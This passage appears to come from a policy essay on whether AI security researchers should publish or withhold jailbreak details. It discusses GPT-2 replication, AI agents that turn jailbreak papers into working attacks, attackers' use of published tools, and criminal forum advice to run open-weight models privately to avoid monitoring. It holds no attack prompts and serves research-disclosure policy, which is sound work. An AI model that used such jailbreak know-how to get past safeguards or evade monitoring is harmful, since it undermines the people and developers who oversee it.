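Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, was less successful. He used at least as much hardware as OpenAI but lacked some details of its training process. In his *Addendum*, he reported that his model had an error score of 43.79 on one standard test, compared with 18.67 for GPT-2. He had planned to release the model but decided against it after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. He thought even a weak copy might save someone else part of the cost of training a better one.

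The missing details therefore slowed Leahy much more than the Brown students, who could start from another team's code. Voluntary restraint also kept copies from the public. Several groups could have published, and one did, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy was no longer workable once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released smaller versions, because motivated people could replicate the rest.

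The cost barrier has since almost disappeared. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate that training GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000. By January 2026, a programmer could spend about three hours and $73 training a model that scored higher than GPT-2 on a standard set of tests. A team that relies on cost to keep others from repeating its work should expect less protection each year.

### When AI tools can fill in the missing parts

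Leahy had to work out the missing details himself. AI agents can now do some of this work. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that the best of the four agents it tested reproduced the main result of 15% of ordinary machine-learning papers that came without code, compared with 41% of papers whose authors had released everything.

The two groups contained different papers, so the difference does not cleanly measure the effect of withholding code. Each agent also tried each paper only once, and failed attempts used an average of 29% of the computing time allowed, so more persistent agents might do better. *LMR-BENCH* (2025) also found that leading models had persistent trouble rebuilding missing code from language research papers. Human researchers can often reproduce papers without the code too. Salunkhe and colleagues cite one long effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers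 this way.

Most of these were ordinary papers, but the same ability applies to papers that describe attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns published jailbreak papers into working programs for testing defences.

**A description that is safe to publish today may therefore become operational later, even if its text doesn't change.** In the earlier invented example, a reader needed 40 hours to turn a description of a jailbreak's stages into a working attack, and 5 hours to complete a prompt template. If an AI agent did nine-tenths of the work, a reader starting from the description would need only 4 hours, so the description would be about as dangerous as the template used to be.

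A research team cannot withdraw a published description once AI tools can turn it into a working attack, so before publishing it should consider what those tools may be able to do while the flaw remains open. For a chatbot whose vendor will probably block the jailbreak within weeks, today's tools are a reasonable guide. For an open-weight model that people may run for years, the team should allow for more capable tools. Publishing less also hinders defenders, who can use AI agents to turn a description into a test of their own products.

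### Do attackers use published research?

Threat-intelligence companies sometimes trace attackers' software to its source. The clearest recent case involves a published tool rather than a paper. In early 2026, Amazon reported that a suspected Russian-speaking attacker had used AI in a campaign against FortiGate network security devices. Amazon gave the security company Team Cymru the address of one of the attacker's servers. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* reports that the server was running CyberStrikeAI, a security-testing program that anyone can download, and had communicated with the targeted devices.

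CyberStrikeAI's developer put the program on the code-sharing site GitHub in November 2025. Between 20 January and 26 February 2026, Team Cymru saw 21 internet addresses running it, some of which may have belonged to legitimate testers. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attacker had used the program to carry out the campaign, but the evidence Team Cymru published for that link comes from one server. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, found that the attacker also relied on well-known open-source tools once inside a network. Withholding CyberStrikeAI might have slowed the campaign, but the attacker would still have had other tools.

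Attackers also showed early interest in HexStrike AI, another published security-testing tool. Security Affairs' *Crooks turn HexStrike AI into a weapon for fresh vulnerabilities* describes posts that the security company Check Point found on criminal forums within hours of the tool's release. Some users claimed it could cut the time needed to exploit a flaw from days to under ten minutes, but boasts on a forum are poor evidence of successful attacks.

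Investigators can also mistake research for crime. The security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment), which it named PromptLock. Two days later ESET learned that the program was a prototype from New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that ESET found the program on VirusTotal, a site that scans files for malware, after the researchers uploaded it there. A count of AI-enabled criminal attacks that included PromptLock would have been wrong, because PromptLock was a laboratory experiment.

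These cases support withholding ready-made attack code more than they support withholding explanations. But they include only what investigators could detect. Team Cymru found CyberStrikeAI because the server displayed the program's name. An attacker who read a paper and wrote new code from it would leave no such label. Attackers also learn from each other. Check Point Research (2026) describes forum users who share methods and recommend running open-weight models on private computers to avoid monitoring. Even if investigators recognized a technique from a paper, they might not be able to tell whether the attacker learned it there.

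### What withholding costs research

Withholding material makes results harder for other researchers to reproduce. A team that wants to slow attackers may find the gap between 15% and 41% in the RECLAIM tests reassuring, but the gap also suggests how much harder it is for honest researchers to check a paper without code. The Brown students couldn't tell whether they had filtered their training data the same way as OpenAI, which had not released the details. They tried several times to contact the GPT-2 researchers, without success.

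A failed attempt to reproduce a jailbreak result may not prove the original wrong. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that a jailbreak may work on one model but fail on another trained separately from the same data recipe. An outsider who tries similar prompts on a similar model could therefore get a different result even if the original team made no mistake. To check the original result, the outsider would need the same prompts and the same model.

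Withholding can also make a claim hard to dispute. CSET reports that many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI had held back GPT-2 to create hype. They could test the small version but could not check OpenAI's claims about the largest. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, supported a gradual release but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Outsiders had the same difficulty with Leahy's copy. He announced it as a replication, then found with OpenAI's help that he had made basic mistakes, including letting training and test data mix. While his model stayed private, the public had to rely on him to correct the claim.

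Few alignment papers give outsiders much to check. In Navaie's pilot study, only one of the ten papers met his standard for transparency. Fear of misuse may be one reason, but authors also leave out code because it is untidy, belongs to their employer or takes time to document. A team that withholds material for safety should say so, because readers cannot otherwise tell why it is missing.

Researchers who depend on published attacks may test their defences against old ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked safeguards in real products. The jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty, government AI institutes in the UK and the US, and academic papers. Earlier studies relied mainly on academic attacks, and the academic examples the paper cites date from 2023 and 2024.

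Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new filter blocks 95% of published attacks but only 60% of newer attacks that skilled testers have found and kept private. A university laboratory without access to the private attacks would report 95%, and a company might install the filter because of that figure. More careful testing would not reveal the problem, because the laboratory would need the private attacks to measure the difference.

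The same arrangement favours well-connected groups. A researcher inside a large AI company, or at a government institute that works with one, can test a defence against recent attacks and publish a more convincing paper, which helps them get more access. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 had a similar effect. Its four partners could study the largest model months before release, after what Solaiman and colleagues call extensive negotiation. Other researchers had to wait or train their own. Even OpenAI had trouble contacting the groups that had replicated GPT-2, because it was often unclear whom to approach about unreleased work.

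### Partial remedies

A team can sometimes release enough for others to check most of its work. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* came with the code, the weights of the models trained for the study and a record of how each answer was graded. The authors left out the answers and identified each prompt by a number and its source instead of printing the text. Readers can recalculate the success rates from the grades. They can also look up the prompts in the public datasets and generate new answers, but they cannot check the grader against the original answers.

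This works because the study used no new jailbreaks or harmful requests. Its models were small and built entirely from public parts, so releasing them gave attackers little. The fictional team could publish its grades the same way, but its prompts are new, so outsiders would still have to trust that the attack works.

Vetted access lets a few outsiders test the prompts, and a hash commitment lets them confirm later that nobody has changed the files. Most researchers would still be unable to use the material, and those with access would have to publish their results without it. A shared testing service could run researchers' defences against private attacks and return only the success rates. Most researchers could then test against recent attacks without seeing the prompts. But somebody would have to pay for the service, keep the prompts secure and decide who could use it. An attacker could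 also submit many slightly different defences to learn what the hidden prompts contain, so the service would have to limit the number of tests.

Outsiders may also rebuild the missing material. The Brown students made an open version of OpenAI's private dataset to train their copy of GPT-2. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reports close to 500,000 downloads of the open version a month. The release greatly helped research, but it also ended whatever protection keeping the original private had provided. *Jailbreak Foundry* involves the same trade-off, since it could give defenders more recent attacks to test against and also save attackers the work of rebuilding them.

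Conferences could at least make authors explain their choices. Happe and Cito recommend asking authors what concrete steps they took to prevent misuse, what harm remains and how defenders can protect themselves. They also want authors to report safeguard bypasses to the model's developer. Authors could meet these requirements without releasing anything dangerous. But Happe and Cito warn that current conference rules mostly require authors to write about risks, so authors may comply without doing more to reduce them.

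### The missing evidence

**No study has measured whether AI findings published in full are misused more than similar findings published with details withheld.** Such a study would need a very large sample. Suppose attackers misuse 4% of findings within a year when researchers publish everything, and withholding details halves this to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,100 findings in each group, whereas Happe and Cito found only 54 papers in their whole field.

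The researchers would also have to publish dangerous material at random, which no ethics board should allow. They could instead vary the length of the delay for low-risk findings, but the result might not apply to the findings people worry about most. Google Project Zero's move from 90 days to 60 and then 30 will also let researchers compare outcomes before and after each change. Those comparisons will cover software flaws, where attackers can often work from the patch, so they will be weak evidence about jailbreaks in open-weight models.

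Records of what attackers read are rarer still. OpenAI could monitor public forums in 2019, but it could not see private planning. Companies that run chatbots can see users' prompts, so they could count how often a jailbreak appears before and after a paper publishes it. They could release the totals without naming users or printing the prompts. This would show whether publication increases attempts on their own services, but it would miss people who run models privately. The companies would also need to separate attackers from researchers trying to reproduce the paper.

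Evidence that withholding details can prevent misuse often goes unreported. An attacker who gives up because a paper lacks one step has no reason to tell anyone, and a research team has little reason to publicize that a reviewer removed a dangerous table the day before publication. Failures can also go unnoticed, for example when a private prompt leaks and the team never finds out.

Research teams could fill part of this gap from the logs they keep when they withhold something. At each review date, they could report whether the withheld prompts had appeared elsewhere, how long that took, and whether the prompts seemed to have been leaked or discovered independently. They could also report how long a colleague needed to rebuild the attack from the public version. Reports from a few dozen teams would give the first estimate of how quickly others rediscover jailbreaks.
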